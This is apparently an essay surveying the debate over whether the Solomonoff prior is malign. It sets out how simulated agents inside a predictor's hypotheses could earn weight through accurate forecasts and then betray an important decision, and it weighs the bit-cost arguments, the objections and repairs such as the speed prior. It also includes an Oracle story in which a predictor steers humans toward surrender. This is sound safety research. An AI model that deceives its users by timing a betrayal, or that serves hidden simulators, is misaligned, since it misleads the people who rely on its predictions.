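The command that prints "Hello, world!" takes 22 characters in ordinary Python and 67 when written directly in python^10. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs text as a program. Writing exec in python^10 takes 40 characters, and the original command can then go inside parentheses and quotation marks, for a total of 66. This saves only one character, but it shortens a program with 1,000 letters from more than 10,000 characters to little more than 1,000. Nearly every shortest program in python^10 is therefore a Python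 program with exec in front. If the designers of python^10 had removed a dangerous feature of Python, the shortest programs would restore it by using exec.

A universe whose inhabitants simulate ours could serve as exec. Xu lists four programs that predict what a certain person will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates our entire universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. The third program may well be shorter than the second, despite its enormous running time, because the early universe was much simpler than the Earth is now. But it also has to locate one typist in all of space and time. The fourth avoids some of this difficulty if the other universe is simple and its inhabitants have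 already found the typist for reasons of their own.

### A ledger in bits

The comparison is easier to follow with the costs written out. These figures are invented, and they are far too small to be realistic.

| Part of the description | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 30 bits | 15 bits, for a simpler universe |
| Initial conditions | 10 bits | 10 bits |
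| Locator | 60 bits, for one sensor on Earth | 25 bits, for a channel that the agents control |
| Agents who take up the scheme | none | 10 bits, if one civilisation in 1,000 does |
| Choice of target | none, since the locator fixes it | 30 bits, for one important prediction among all of them |
| Total | 100 bits | 90 bits |

The locator is the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the simulated world to read off the data. In the intended hypothesis, it is probably the part that takes the most bits. It has to pick out a galaxy, a planet and a device, follow the device as it moves, and specify how magnetic patterns on a hard drive represent a string of bits. If quantum events have many outcomes that all occur, it must also specify which branch of history to follow. Some participants in the debate guess that the laws of our universe would take a few hundred bits and the whole intended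 hypothesis more than 10,000.

The agents in a malign hypothesis can keep their locator short by putting the data somewhere a short program can specify, whereas nobody built the sensor on Earth to be easy to specify in this way.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a version of the ledger by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Write *K*(*a* | *b*) for the description length of *a* given *b*, *P* for the laws, *I* for our initial conditions and *I*′ for those of the simulators. The two totals are then

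intended: *K*(*P*) + *K*(*I* | *P*) + *K*(our planet | *P*, *I*)

malign: *K*(*P*) + *K*(*I*′ | *P*) + *K*(a simulation of our planet | *P*, *I*′)

The laws cancel out of the comparison, neither set of initial conditions has an obvious advantage, and a simulation need not be harder to locate than a planet. Dai then supposes that the simulators run a trillion copies of our planet. If a random locator is equally likely to land anywhere in either universe, it is a trillion times as likely to find one of the copies as the original, which gives the malign hypothesis an advantage of about 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations like ours quite often go on to build such simulations, and the advantage would disappear if only one in a trillion did.

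Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the simulators must also specify which planet to simulate. He changed his mind because they would care only about planets with decision-makers on them. If one planet in a billion has any, they need 30 fewer bits to specify ours. The intended hypothesis doesn't save these bits, because the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the data come from something that thinks rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Wyeth calls this a mistake in the prior, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. In his version of the argument, the outcome depends on whether the physics of the simulators' universe takes more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet.

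Xu estimates the length of malign hypotheses using programs that hobbyists have written to be as short as possible. The shortest versions of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure because simulators can concentrate on predictors whose reference machine happens to suit them. An initial pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells adds 8 bytes, and a rule for sampling one cell at long intervals adds perhaps 2, for a total of 16. Xu settles on a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, for a universe with agents in it.

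Xu compares this with the amount of data that the predictor would have seen before any important decision. Xu thinks it would take at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits, to show that somebody was using the Solomonoff prior, with a particular reference machine, for something important. If any hypothesis that fits the data needs about a million bytes, specifying a universe with agents takes at most a thousandth of that length. The rest can specify details that make the agents more likely to want this particular decision.

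Both figures are questionable. Nobody has shown that intelligent life ever emerges from 64 cells in the Game of Life, and Xu's evidence is that small patterns can grow for ever or, in a variant of the game, copy themselves. The megabyte is the wrong figure to compare with the simulators' universe, because Xu describes it as *raw* information, whereas the intended hypothesis compresses the data. If that hypothesis really takes something like 10,000 bits, then a universe at the top of Xu's range takes almost as many, even before the agents have chosen a channel or a target. Any part of the megabyte that is pure noise adds the same number of bits to both hypotheses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The figures make it plausible that a universe with agents takes few bits to specify, but they don't establish whether it takes few enough for the malign hypothesis to compete with the intended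 one.

### What the simulators already know

Choosing a target takes the simulators relatively few bits because they don't choose among all possible strings. Participants in the debate call this reduction the anthropic update, after reasoning that draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular sort of observer. Its two parts are often called the importance update and the lexical update.

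The importance update comes from the simulators' motives. They gain nothing by predicting a sensor that nobody uses, so they consider only data used in important decisions. Xu guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important, which saves them about 10 bits. Christiano has used one string in a quadrillion as an illustration, which would save them about 50 bits.

The lexical update comes from the simulators' physics. Their physicists might find that a 22-state Turing machine generates their universe and that every other way of writing its laws is clumsier. A predictor would then give their universe a large weight only if its own reference machine resembled a Turing machine. Christiano supposes that perhaps one civilisation in a million would define its prior that way. The physicists can ignore the others and put a million times as much predictive effort into those that remain. Xu guesses that,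 of the universes that use such a prior, between one in a million and one in a billion have a reference machine that suits a given group of simulators, which gives an update of about 20 to 30 bits.

Together, Xu's two factors multiply the simulators' weight by between a billion and a trillion, which is 30 to 40 bits. Both factors are guesses, as Xu acknowledges. There is no data on civilisations in other universes to check them against, and making either factor 1,000 times larger or smaller would change the total by about 10 bits.

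A short program might also make these updates without containing any agents. It would search through possible worlds for data on which someone is basing an important decision, print those data, and never turn malign. If this program were shorter than the malign hypotheses, the prior would be safe. Christiano thinks it would usually be longer, because it has to describe the prior that the decision-maker is using, and a simple reference machine needs many more bits to describe itself than to describe the simplest universes. Critics answer that the simulators face the same overhead. If life can arise from simple laws, a computer that carries out the search might arise just as easily.

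The lexical update is supposed to favour the simulators even if "an important prediction" can be written briefly. Suppose our world takes 300 bits to specify on reference machine *V*. The direct program needs another 10 bits to pick out an important prediction in that world, 20 to say that the predictor uses *V*, and 30 to pick our prediction from the rest, for a total of 360. Simulators in a universe that is simple on *V* already want important predictions and have *V* in mind, so the malign hypothesis doesn't need the 10 and 20 bits. It needs 330 bits for our world and our prediction, plus the bits that specify the simulators, their universe and their channel. It therefore receives more weight than the direct program if those add fewer than 30 bits.

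One doubt about this saving was that simulators who find their universe simple on *V* might lose interest in worlds that are simple only on some other machine, *U*. If our world were one of those, their weaker motivation would cancel out the advantage of their knowledge. Christiano replied that *U* does not enter the calculation, because a predictor who uses *V* measures the complexity of our world, the simulators' world and the direct program on *V*, so the saving remains. The person who raised the doubt accepted this.

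### What one betrayal costs

The totals in the ledger above give the malign hypothesis a prior weight of 2^-90 and the intended hypothesis a weight of 2^-100. As long as both predict the data equally well, the odds in favor of the malign hypothesis stay at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If the data have ruled out every other hypothesis, the malign one has 99.9 per cent of the posterior probability, even though every prediction so far has been excellent.

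The mixture then makes a prediction that the agents care about. The intended hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of 1, and the agents give it 0. The mixture gives it 1/1,025, for a log loss of about 10 bits. If someone observes the outcome and updates the mixture on it, the malign hypothesis's weight drops to zero and the intended hypothesis holds all the weight from then on.

The regret bound allows this betrayal, which uses only 10 of the 100 bits of extra loss permitted here. But the agents chose which forecast to spoil. If that forecast concerned an irreversible action, the correction comes too late. If nobody ever learns the outcome, no correction happens.

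The agents could also use up their lead more slowly. If they give a true outcome a probability of one half where the intended hypothesis gives it 1, the odds of their hypothesis against the intended one fall by a factor of two. A lead of 10 bits allows ten distortions of this size before the two hypotheses are level, and a lead of 40 bits allows 40.

Wyeth treats all the possible dates of a betrayal as one hypothesis with an unknown date, which loses weight each time a likely date passes without a betrayal. The likeliest dates have short descriptions, and these run out, so after a long record of honest prediction the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow so slowly that Wyeth thinks the possibility could distort forecasts for many years, especially around important moments. Dai adds that simulators can abandon a simulation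 after interfering with it and start a fresh copy from the untouched present, which would maintain the simulations' combined weight.

### Does turning malign add to the length?

A program that always predicts correctly seems simpler than one that predicts correctly up to a certain point and then predicts incorrectly. In the alternating device that switches to printing 1 after eight symbols, the switch is an extra instruction that takes additional bits to specify. Many people first respond to Christiano's argument by saying that a malign hypothesis must also need extra bits. Some add that it must describe both the true data and agents clever enough to deceive.

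Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a simple universe and a rule for reading it, but not the switch or the deception. The inhabitants work out for themselves that predicting accurately and then betraying once would serve their ends, just as people in our universe worked out chess openings that aren't written into the laws of physics.

A smaller penalty remains, because not every civilisation would behave this way. If one in 1,000 does, specifying a history in which it happens takes about 10 bits. Christiano suggests that a reluctant civilisation could even take part with a probability of 1 per cent, which would cut its expected use of resources by 99 per cent and add only 7 bits to the penalty.

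Sceptics are suspicious of that suggestion. Someone who thinks a pair of shoes isn't worth $100 gains nothing from a 1 per cent chance of having to buy them, because the expected price and the expected benefit fall by the same proportion. Christiano answers that influence over a prediction doesn't fall in proportion to weight. If the agents outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 per cent of the forecast, and with half the weight they would still control 99.8 per cent. This answer applies only if the agents already far outweigh the intended hypothesis, so it can't help show that they do.

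### Reaching a channel that somebody reads

Simple reading rules tend to start at the beginning of time. In the Game of Life, the easiest cell to specify is one that was alive in the starting pattern, and the easiest time to start reading is step zero, long before any agents exist to influence the cell. Most of our own universe is also too far away for people ever to affect. The agents might therefore control only channels with long descriptions.

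Christiano replies, as Xu reports, that the intended hypothesis has the same problem. It has to start reading nearly 14 billion years after the Big Bang, when a certain camera exists, and any trick for describing that late start briefly is available to the agents as well. Large round numbers have short descriptions, so "start at step 10^100" takes hardly more bits to specify than "start at step 0". Alternatively, the rule can be to start at a pattern that would never occur naturally, which the agents can produce whenever they like.

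Wyeth is less sure. He lists late starting times among the obstacles, and he worries that if a program identifies the right moment by describing intelligence, a program that looks for intelligence in *our* world would be even shorter. Dates that happen to have short descriptions avoid this problem, provided that the agents are ready when one arrives.

Some channels also run too fast for the agents. A rule might read a cell at every step, while the agents need many steps to compute each bit. Xu points out that they could compute everything beforehand and broadcast the results later, but the physics of a universe may not let anyone set a cell at will on every step. The agents would then have to use the simplest channel they can control. In reply to this whole line of objection, defenders of the prior have asked for a real asymmetry, since the locator accounts for nearly all the length of the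 intended hypothesis and the agents need a locator too. Christiano's is that the agents can search for the channel that is simplest to specify, whereas the camera is wherever somebody happened to put it.

### Guessing which channel counts

The agents cannot observe their own output. The machine writes on its output tape but never reads it, so nothing in the simulated universe depends on the tape's contents. For every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally short machine writes 0. A machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", has 3^80 possible output rules, so specifying one takes about 127 bits. The inhabitants have no direct evidence about which rule is real, so intelligence and effort do not help them guess it.

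On this view, the agents cannot tell whether an action makes the next bit more likely to be a 1 or a 0. They also have a reason to keep doing what they have been doing if they believe that someone is running their universe because its output has matched some real data so far. Their behavior has worked, and a deliberate error would end the run, which most of them would presumably oppose.

Christiano accepts the ignorance but argues that the agents' guesses only have to be right in *some* of the programs that contain them, because those programs supply the weight. The possibility that 0 and 1 are swapped halves both the chance that a given program prints the agents' message and the chance that a program prints the bits from the camera, so the odds between them do not change. An agent also cannot aim for a 1 at the critical prediction and produce a 0 by mistake. If the rule swaps the two symbols,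 it flips the entire sequence, and the hypothesis fails on the first few symbols, long before that prediction.

He also points out that the agents could act on several guesses at once. They could send the message through the most energetic events in their universe, arrange star-sized lumps of matter to spell it out, and build a vast number of ordinary cameras that all record it. He supposes that one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out a particular camera on the old Earth and that one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events, which would give the agents an advantage of 400 bits. He invented both exponents to show how an advantage could arise, and a sceptic could propose others.

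The worry about ending the run depends on taking the simulation too literally. The Solomonoff prior is a sum over all programs, and nobody has to run any of them. A predictor can only reason about the sum, and the agents can only guess what it will conclude. The argument requires programs whose output has not yet begun when the agents start to act, much as the intended hypothesis prints nothing until the camera exists. However, agents whom nobody runs may doubt that their choices affect anyone's reasoning. Christiano concedes that the argument would fail if none of them believed their choices had this effect. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a separate difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asking whether agents in a computable universe could find out enough about an incomputable prior.

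### Rival agents

Different simulators would want different things. If as many push a prediction up as push it down, their efforts might cancel out, and simulators who foresaw this would not try.

Xu gives two reasons to doubt it. For any given reference machine, a single simple universe may have most of the influence, since a runner-up that needs 10 more bits has about a thousandth of the weight. Simulators with different values would also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over any particular one. Even 100 equally powerful groups could avoid a stalemate if each tried to influence the prediction with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise left it alone. More speculatively, each group could work out what the others would agree to, and they could all push for the same compromise without ever communicating.

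Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, this would not restore the right answer. Suppose the true outcome is 1, and two groups of simulators each hold almost half the weight. If one group forces the prediction to 1 and the other forces it to 0, the mixture gives 1 a probability of about one half, while the intended hypothesis would have been certain of it. Both groups predicted correctly until then, so their weights add up against the intended hypothesis.

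Competition would not deter everyone from trying to influence the prior, because if hardly anyone tried, the few who did would have a great deal of influence, and others would have a reason to join them. Christiano concludes that attempts would stop increasing only when simulators held most of the weight. That follows if the attempts take few of the simulators' resources, but otherwise the increase would stop much earlier.

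### Attempts to add up the bits

The most detailed estimate on the sceptical side came out of the argument over channels. It assigns a malign hypothesis 96 bits: 18 for a universe in which agents emerge, 18 for an output that has not yet begun, 40 for a good guess at a channel, 15 for the decision to imitate important data, and 5 for the betrayal. It assigns 30 bits to the direct program, which searches for important data and contains no agents. The direct program would therefore receive 2^66 times as much weight as the malign hypothesis, and it would go on predicting correctly.

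Christiano questioned several entries. The last two add up to 20 bits, meaning that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also proposed a shorter malign hypothesis, a program that searches many worlds for the kind of pattern that agents would build as a signal and then prints what the pattern encodes. This replaces the first three entries with one, and he thought it extremely likely that a deliberate signal is easier to describe than "data on which somebody is basing an important decision". Neither side had written out either program, but the sceptical side agreed that the change would save many bits, reduced its estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, and guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

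The remaining disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. The original estimates for the channels entry alone ranged from 18 to 150 bits, and an error of 66 bits would reverse the conclusion. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that the replies to objections never estimate the central quantities, which are the number of short programs that contain such agents and the number that contain people who use the prior for decisions. Xu thinks it quite likely that simulators control a non-trivial fraction of the prior for an important decision. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe has to meet so many conditions and still begins with no great advantage over the alternatives.

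## Testing whether the attack is possible and whether the prior is at fault

The bit counts depend on the assumption that agents inside a program can work out what users of the Solomonoff prior will do with it. Nostalgebraist doubts this, because the prior is incomputable and everything the agents do, including any simulation of us, is part of a computation. Even if the agents can do it, it is unclear whether the resulting predictions are mistakes, because a predictor that is probably in a simulation may be right to expect interference.

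### Agents who cannot compute their target

Suppose the simulators look for a civilisation that uses the Solomonoff prior before making an important decision. If that civilisation can somehow compute the prior, which is incomputable, then no program can fully simulate the civilisation. Otherwise, it must be using a computable substitute. The simulators can work out how the substitute behaves, but they may have no influence over it. They do influence the real prior, because they live in a short program, but they cannot work out their effect on it.

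The substitute has to run the simulators' own program, or they could not influence it. A simulation of the civilisation therefore contains a copy of the simulators' universe, along with galaxies and rival programs that also take time to run. Suppose the civilisation's universe needs 1,000 steps to advance this copy by one. At step one billion of their own history, the simulators have seen the copy reach step one million at most. By the time they see somebody read a prediction off the copy, the matching moment in their own history is long past. They could extrapolate, since people who read a channel once will probably read it again. But to know which prediction to distort, they would have to forecast another civilisation's affairs far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

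Speed also matters because people who build a predictor for practical use want answers soon, so they will favour fast programs. A program that simulates the history of a universe before it prints anything is short but extremely slow, so it gets a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior but hardly any in a practical predictor.

### Predicting the predictor well enough

One answer to the incomputability problem is for the simulators to stop the simulation just before the civilisation first consults the prior. Nothing incomputable has happened by then, and the string that the civilisation is about to feed in already exists. The simulators copy this string into their own channel and add the continuation they want.

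Later consultations are harder because the history now includes an incomputable answer. If the simulators' hypothesis dominated the prior, the simulators know the answer because they wrote it. Otherwise they can guess it, which adds one bit of description for each bit of the answer. The intended hypothesis generally needs the same extra bits, because no program can compute those answers. This seems to me to save the argument in the case of a civilisation that stumbles on a device for computing the prior, but it doesn't help when a computable substitute replaces the prior.

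For those, defenders reply that the simulators only have to anticipate the predictor well enough, using a more efficient algorithm, rather than run it. Such gaps in efficiency are common. One defender compares the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess which signals of reliability the officials look for and provide them without building a second government to practise on. A critic pointed out that the other nine can do the same, so at most the best-placed expert succeeds. However, the argument needs only one successful group.

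Defenders of the reply accept that it doesn't apply to a predictor that already makes the best possible use of its computing power. No program inside such a predictor could predict better with less computation, so agents would have no opportunity to attack. The defenders doubt that anyone builds predictors like this.

### Approximations inside approximations

"Well enough" may hide the real difficulty. Nostalgebraist suspects that treating the simulators as if they could compute the prior exactly is a mistake, like dropping a small term from an equation when the term matters. Physicists often drop small terms and get nearly the right answer, but sometimes the answer is wrong however small the term is. For example, air has very little viscosity, but a theory that sets it to zero misses the thin layer of slow air around a wing and so gets the forces on the wing wrong.

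If we compute the prior exactly, the simulators in it know that same prior, so the regress ends after one step. If we only approximate it, the simulators have a rough model of the prior, which contains rougher simulators with a still rougher model, and so on. The result at the top level depends on the whole series, which might settle, or its errors might grow until the bottom levels are useless. Nostalgebraist does not claim to know which would happen, but objects that the idealised argument leaves this question out. There is also no reason to expect the first error to be small, since nobody can tell how close an approximation is to the prior.

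The defender answers that people cope with nested reasoning all the time. A chess program has to model an opponent who is modeling the program, and it plays quite well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. He thinks the simulators' problem is probably similar, though he is not very confident.

A third participant doubted that a prediction could carry a message if it affects the outcome it predicts. If people see a prediction and do the opposite, the only consistent forecast is an even chance, which carries no information. If they do whatever is predicted, many forecasts would come true, and nothing determines which one is made. The defender replied that a forecast can still carry information. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the forecast has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Neither participant had a formal model, though both wanted one.

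Showing that the attack is possible would require specifying a computable predictor and proving that one of its hypotheses contains suitable agents. The agents would have to anticipate the important questions, and their hypothesis would have to run within the predictor's time limit and keep more weight than the intended hypothesis until they betrayed the predictor. Showing that the attack is impossible would require a general reason why such agents fail, such as a proof that the errors in nested models always swamp the message.

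The discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* includes a candidate for such a test, a prior that gives equal weight to every program of up to *N* bits and stops each one after *T* steps. The usual regret bound still holds against any predictor that fits within these limits. Our universe takes far too long to simulate, so the surviving hypotheses are shortcuts. A critic worried that one of them might be an efficient reasoner with aims of its own. The proposer thought the error bounds ruled this out, and the critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how. The critic is right that the bound alone doesn't rule it out, because an agent could still choose where to make its errors.

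### The conditions for an attack

Wyeth was a sceptic until April 2025, when he said a conversation with Sam Eisenstat at a conference had changed his mind. He calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the predictor's Predictoria, and lists what each must be like.

For the attack to work, Adversaria must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must have plenty of spare computing power and care a great deal about influencing other computable universes. Wyeth suspects that caring about this so much is a philosophical mistake. The inhabitants may also have to coordinate with rival simulators, whom they can't easily reason about. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, because Adversaria would need far more simulations to include a complex universe. The predictor must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

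If each of these eight conditions held independently in one case out of ten, together they would put the malign hypothesis at a disadvantage of about 27 bits. Wei Dai imagines his trillion copies of our planet as full physical reconstructions, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The copies' advantage of 40 bits would more than offset that disadvantage.

However, the advantage depends on how the locator works. One reply in the same discussion is that a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one. If the locator first finds the simulators' computer and then specifies a copy by number, a typical number takes 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Dai's figure requires a locator that works more like picking a random point in the universe, so that having more copies makes it more likely to land on one. Nobody has shown which kind of locator dominates the prior.

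### Why the influence fades slowly

Wyeth argues by counting that the simulators' influence must fade. Fewer than 2^30 descriptions are shorter than 30 bits, so at most about a billion moments can have one. A predictor that makes a forecast every second makes 2^30 forecasts in about 34 years. After 3,400 years, at most 1 per cent of its forecasts can have come at such moments. If the simulators intervene only at moments with short descriptions, the threat to an ordinary forecast becomes very small.

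But the malign hypothesis keeps its weight as long as some future moment has a short description. Suppose it starts with a 40-bit lead over the intended hypothesis and spreads its weight over possible dates of betrayal according to their description lengths. One such date is "second number 10^100", long after the stars have burnt out. If it takes 30 bits to describe, that date alone holds 2^-30 of the malign weight. This is still 1,024 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, and honest predictions before that date cannot reduce it.

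Important decisions are also likely to be among the moments with short descriptions. For example, "the first time anyone asks this predictor about a war" is a short description, given a world that contains wars and predictors.

### A predictor that is right to expect interference

Wyeth originally objected that none of this would count as an attack. If the Solomonoff prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, and there are good reasons for that probability, then we should accept it too.

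*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes a similar point with a story. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in. On any normal calculation, they would win the war and be glad of it.

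The Oracle reasons that short simulations of an Oracle at a turning point in history take little computation, so there may be millions of them for every real case, probably run to influence real Oracles. It estimates that the aliens' values are more common across universes than human values, so the typical simulator would favour the aliens. A simulated Oracle that recommends war will therefore later see a disappointed president. The Oracle concludes that giving in is more likely to win approval, and says so.

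The story does not require the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi uses it only because counting simulations in an infinite universe makes no sense unless they are weighted, and description length is one way to weight them. Many simulations in an ordinary place then have the same effect as a single simulation in a place with a very short description. If the universes with short programs turned out to be lifeless, the argument could rely on simulators in universes like ours instead. Wyeth, who was still a sceptic then, welcomed this version because it made clear that the argument had never depended on reliable calculations of description length.

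Matolcsi argues that the Oracle's probabilities are correct and that the humans asked for the wrong thing. A decision in the real world may determine the future of many planets, while the same decision in a simulation affects very little. Suppose the chance of being in a simulation is 99.9 per cent, but a real decision matters a million times as much. Weighted by probability, the stakes are 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, in the real case and about 1 in the simulated case. People who weigh outcomes this way should act almost entirely as if they were not in a simulation. Matolcsi applies this reasoning to himself. He thought there was a decent chance that he would see a message of thanks in the sky when he finished the post, but he would not have bet $100 on it.

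Several commenters blamed the Oracle instead, because its makers wanted to know what would happen in the real world and it answered a question about the average of all its copies. The commenters also doubted that it could infer what simulators want, since simulators might want anything. Matolcsi thinks a superintelligence could learn at least a little about simulators' values, and that nearly all simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out and serves those values.

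The complaint about the question is sound and applies directly to the choice of a reference distribution. The answer to "What will this predictor see next?" depends on whether every copy of the predictor counts or only the original. The Solomonoff prior counts every place in every computable universe where the same data could be read off. Anyone who uses it to define the right prediction accepts that way of counting, perhaps without noticing.

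### What the prior leaves out

One reviewer of Xu's post also thinks the problem extends well beyond the Solomonoff prior, and names three ingredients: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to estimate what simulators would do. The reviewer imagines a being summoned by seven wizards to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but it cannot explain why it is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. Simulators who care about saviours would explain that, so the being starts serving the simulators. An equally intelligent milkmaid would find the idea much less convincing, since nobody has much reason to simulate her.

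On this account, the second ingredient is at fault. The simulators gain most of their advantage from having a shorter locator, and a hypothesis about the laws of nature alone does not need one. Another participant found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any argument about simulators. The reviewer answered that this might change if such a theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

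Wyeth later changed his mind because of a similar but more specific diagnosis, that the Solomonoff prior does not assign high probability to its data coming from something that thinks. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the same imbalance in terms of the anthropic update, which agents inside a hypothesis can make but Solomonoff induction cannot make on its own.

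Wyeth compares the result to a bad proof of God's existence. You were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you, and you should do what He wants. We never expected to be rocks, so we don't find this persuasive.

The two diagnoses explain different parts of the malign hypothesis's advantage. If the prior were conditioned on the fact that a predictor is reading the data, the intended hypothesis would no longer need extra bits to specify it. But simulated predictors are predictors too, so Dai's trillion copies would count exactly as before. The Solomonoff prior is therefore at fault for the part of the advantage that comes from those extra bits. Any further advantage from the number of copies is an instance of the ordinary simulation argument, which would also apply to a better prior unless somebody decided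 that the copies should not count.

### Feedback and practice

Another reviewer of Xu's post attributes the problem to the environment. In any computable world, a predictor with the Solomonoff prior eventually does as well as the best program, so agents that keep distorting its forecasts lose their weight. This guarantee fails if the world contains a second such predictor or reacts to the first one's forecasts, because that world is not computable. The reviewer concludes that malign hypotheses are dangerous only where the prior was already known to fail, and expects the danger to disappear once researchers can handle predictors that are part of their own world.

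The reply was that agents can cause harm without any such loop. They need only recognise important decisions on which nobody will get feedback, and betray people on those. The reviewer agreed that feedback was the better way to describe the problem, and took it to mean that people must be able to tell which answer is right for every kind of question the agents can recognise. Training on enough checked examples of each kind would then remove the agents in advance. This is reassuring for a weather forecaster, but it doesn't help somebody who wants a reference distribution, because they need it for the questions that have no checked answers.

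In 2022 a sceptic tried to prove the prior harmless and ended up about 85 per cent convinced that it is malign. He had expected there to be too many complicated worlds for a few simple ones to manipulate. But on his estimates, the two sides need similar numbers of bits for their laws of physics and their reading rules, and most of the difference lies in picking out one observer. The intended hypothesis has to pick that person out from everyone with a similar brain or computer, while the simulators only have to search among those who consult the prior. The first person ever to consult it is therefore an easy target. A more practical reassurance is that if everybody consults it, the simulators have just as many people to search through and lose their advantage.

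He still thinks almost nothing follows for real AI systems. Nobody has a device that computes the prior, and practical methods ignore hypotheses that take too much computation to run. An AI system might reason about simulators in the abstract, but he doubts it could work out what they want. The reviewer who discussed wizards disagrees, because a sufficiently intelligent system could estimate the simulators' wishes statistically, without running their universe. Present evidence does not settle this. Even if the sceptic is right about practice, a definition of perfect prediction should not contain simulators, since anyone who improved a predictor by that standard would be bringing it closer to the simulators' answers.

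### Refusing to be influenced

Simulators copy a predictor's data only if somebody will act on the distorted forecast. Some participants therefore propose refusing to act on such forecasts. If the simulators can foresee that a person will refuse, they gain nothing by simulating that person and won't do it, so the person's data are no longer evidence of a simulation.

The reasoning resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable forecaster puts a million dollars in the closed box only if she expects you to leave the second one. Taking both always gets you a thousand dollars more than the closed box holds, but the people who find the million are those who reliably leave the second box. Similarly, simulators leave alone the people who reliably ignore them.

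Nostalgebraist suggests that refusal might make the prior safe to trust. If all the agents in all the computable universes use the prior to work out where they are, and they reason alike, then an agent who decides to manipulate others has in effect decided that others will manipulate her. They all do better by abstaining, so none of them manipulates. This argument depends on the manipulators and their victims being alike. His correspondent thought there might be worlds of powerful but naive reasoners, who would be worth deceiving and could not retaliate.

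The main objection, raised by a critic under Wyeth's post, is that a decision procedure relies on beliefs that come from the prior. Under a malign hypothesis, the agent's model of the world begins to predict that most of the available actions will end in disaster, and the agent sees this as an ordinary prediction rather than an enemy's threat. To resist, the agent would have to conclude that its own beliefs are adversarial, and that conclusion is another belief from the same prior. The proposer answered that the probability of being simulated depends on the agent's policy, and is zero under a policy that ignores the simulators. The critic could not see what it would mean for an agent to ignore its own model of the world, and the proposer admitted that nobody has formalised the idea.

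Matolcsi recommends weighing outcomes by their importance. Doing so avoids part of this difficulty, since the agent can believe it is probably simulated and still choose its actions for the case in which it is not. But to weigh outcomes this way, the agent has to know what it values. If an AI system learns its values by watching people, simulators can show it creatures that look human but want what the simulators want, and the system will weigh every outcome by the wrong values.

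A bare predictor only reports probabilities, so it cannot refuse anything. Its designers would have to refuse for it, before anyone asks it a question, by choosing a prior that gives malign hypotheses less weight.

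## Changing the universal prior to remove malign hypotheses

Malign hypotheses benefit because the Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so one repair is to penalize hypotheses that take longer to run. Another is to build into the prior the fact that a predictor is part of some world. A third is to leave the prior unchanged and have the predictor request help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

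### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002. He based it on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in numbered phases. In phase *i*, each program of *n* bits, for *n* up to *i*, gets 2^(*i*−*n*) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Later phases count for less, so a program contributes most to the prior of a string *x* if it prints *x* in an early phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

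*S*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−2 × length(*p*)) / time(*p*) over all programs *p* for *x*,

where time(*p*) is the number of steps that *p* takes to print *x*. They also propose a variant that counts length only once:

*S*′(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length(*p*)) / time(*p*) over all programs *p* for *x*.

Both priors halve a program's weight each time its running time doubles, which is equivalent to adding one bit to its length. Running for a trillion steps is equivalent to adding about 40 bits.

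The loss in accuracy is small for sources that a fast program can predict. If *p* prints the real data, *S*′(*x*) is at least 2^(−length(*p*)) / time(*p*), so the total logarithmic loss is at most length(*p*) + log time(*p*). Suppose *p* has 100 bits and needs *n*² steps to print the first *n* symbols. After a million symbols the bound is 140 bits, compared with 100 under the Solomonoff prior.

Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length. For these sources, the expected extra loss of *S*′ grows at most in proportion to log *n*. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's original prior. That prior counts length twice, so their method only shows that the extra loss is at most as large as the randomness of the source.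 For a fair coin this limit is one bit per symbol, which guarantees nothing. On deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, both priors make only a logarithmic number of errors.

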